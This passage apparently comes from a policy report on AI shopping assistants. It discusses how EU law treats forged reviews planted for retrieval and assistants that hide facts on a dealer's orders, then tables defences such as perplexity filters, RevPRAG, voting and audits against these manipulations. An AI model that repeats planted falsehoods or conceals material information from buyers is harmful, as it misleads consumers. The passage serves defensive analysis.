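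Article 5 is poorly suited to planted documents. It applies to those who sell, deploy or use an AI system, and someone who only posts a forged review does not sell, deploy or use the buyer's assistant. Article 5 is also unlikely to apply to an honest operator whose assistant repeats the forgery, because the preamble discourages inferring intent when the distortion comes from outside the operator's control.

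For slanted advice in an ordinary sale, the EU's older directive on unfair commercial practices is probably more useful. It prohibits traders from leaving out important information when the omission is likely to change a consumer's decision to buy, even if the harm isn't significant. The rule could apply to an assistant that hides the endurance test on its dealer's orders, though someone would first have to discover the omission.

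### Defences and manipulations compared

Entries marked "Tested" are based on experiments, and the others are inferences from how each defence works. Only the test of labels measured what people decided after reading an answer produced with a defence in place.

| Defence | False documents | True but one-sided documents | Instructions to state falsehoods | Instructions to reframe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
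| Blocking user-written sites | Tested for cost, which was small; removes comments on those sites | Should remove them from those sites too | No effect | No effect |
| Perplexity filter | Tested: failed | Likely to fail | No effect | No effect |
| Fact-checking each claim | May catch facts that are on record | Tested: failed | May help if an outsider runs it | Likely to fail |
| Detection from activations (RevPRAG) | Tested: caught at least 97%, on small old models | Unclear | Operator can switch it off | Operator can switch it off |
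| Evaluation agent (Trust Index) | Tested: caught 40% of mixed attacks but no swapped facts in the main test | Likely to fail | Operator can switch it off | Operator can switch it off |
| Separate answers and voting | Tested: works if planted passages are few | Likely to fail if they fill the top-k | No effect | No effect |
| BiasDef | Unclear | Tested: removed most of the slant, with some bad failures | No effect | No effect |
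| "Sponsored" labels | No effect | No effect | Unclear | Tested: no significant effect |
| Published system prompts | No effect | No effect | Should help if accurate and complete | Should help if accurate and complete |
| Outside audits | May find wrong answers | May find a slant | Should help | Should help, with enough volunteers |
| Access to every retrieved source | Little help | Little help | Should expose the contradiction | Helps those who read them |
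| Second assistant run by someone else | Fails if both read the same pages | Fails if both read the same pages | Should expose a disagreement | May expose a disagreement |
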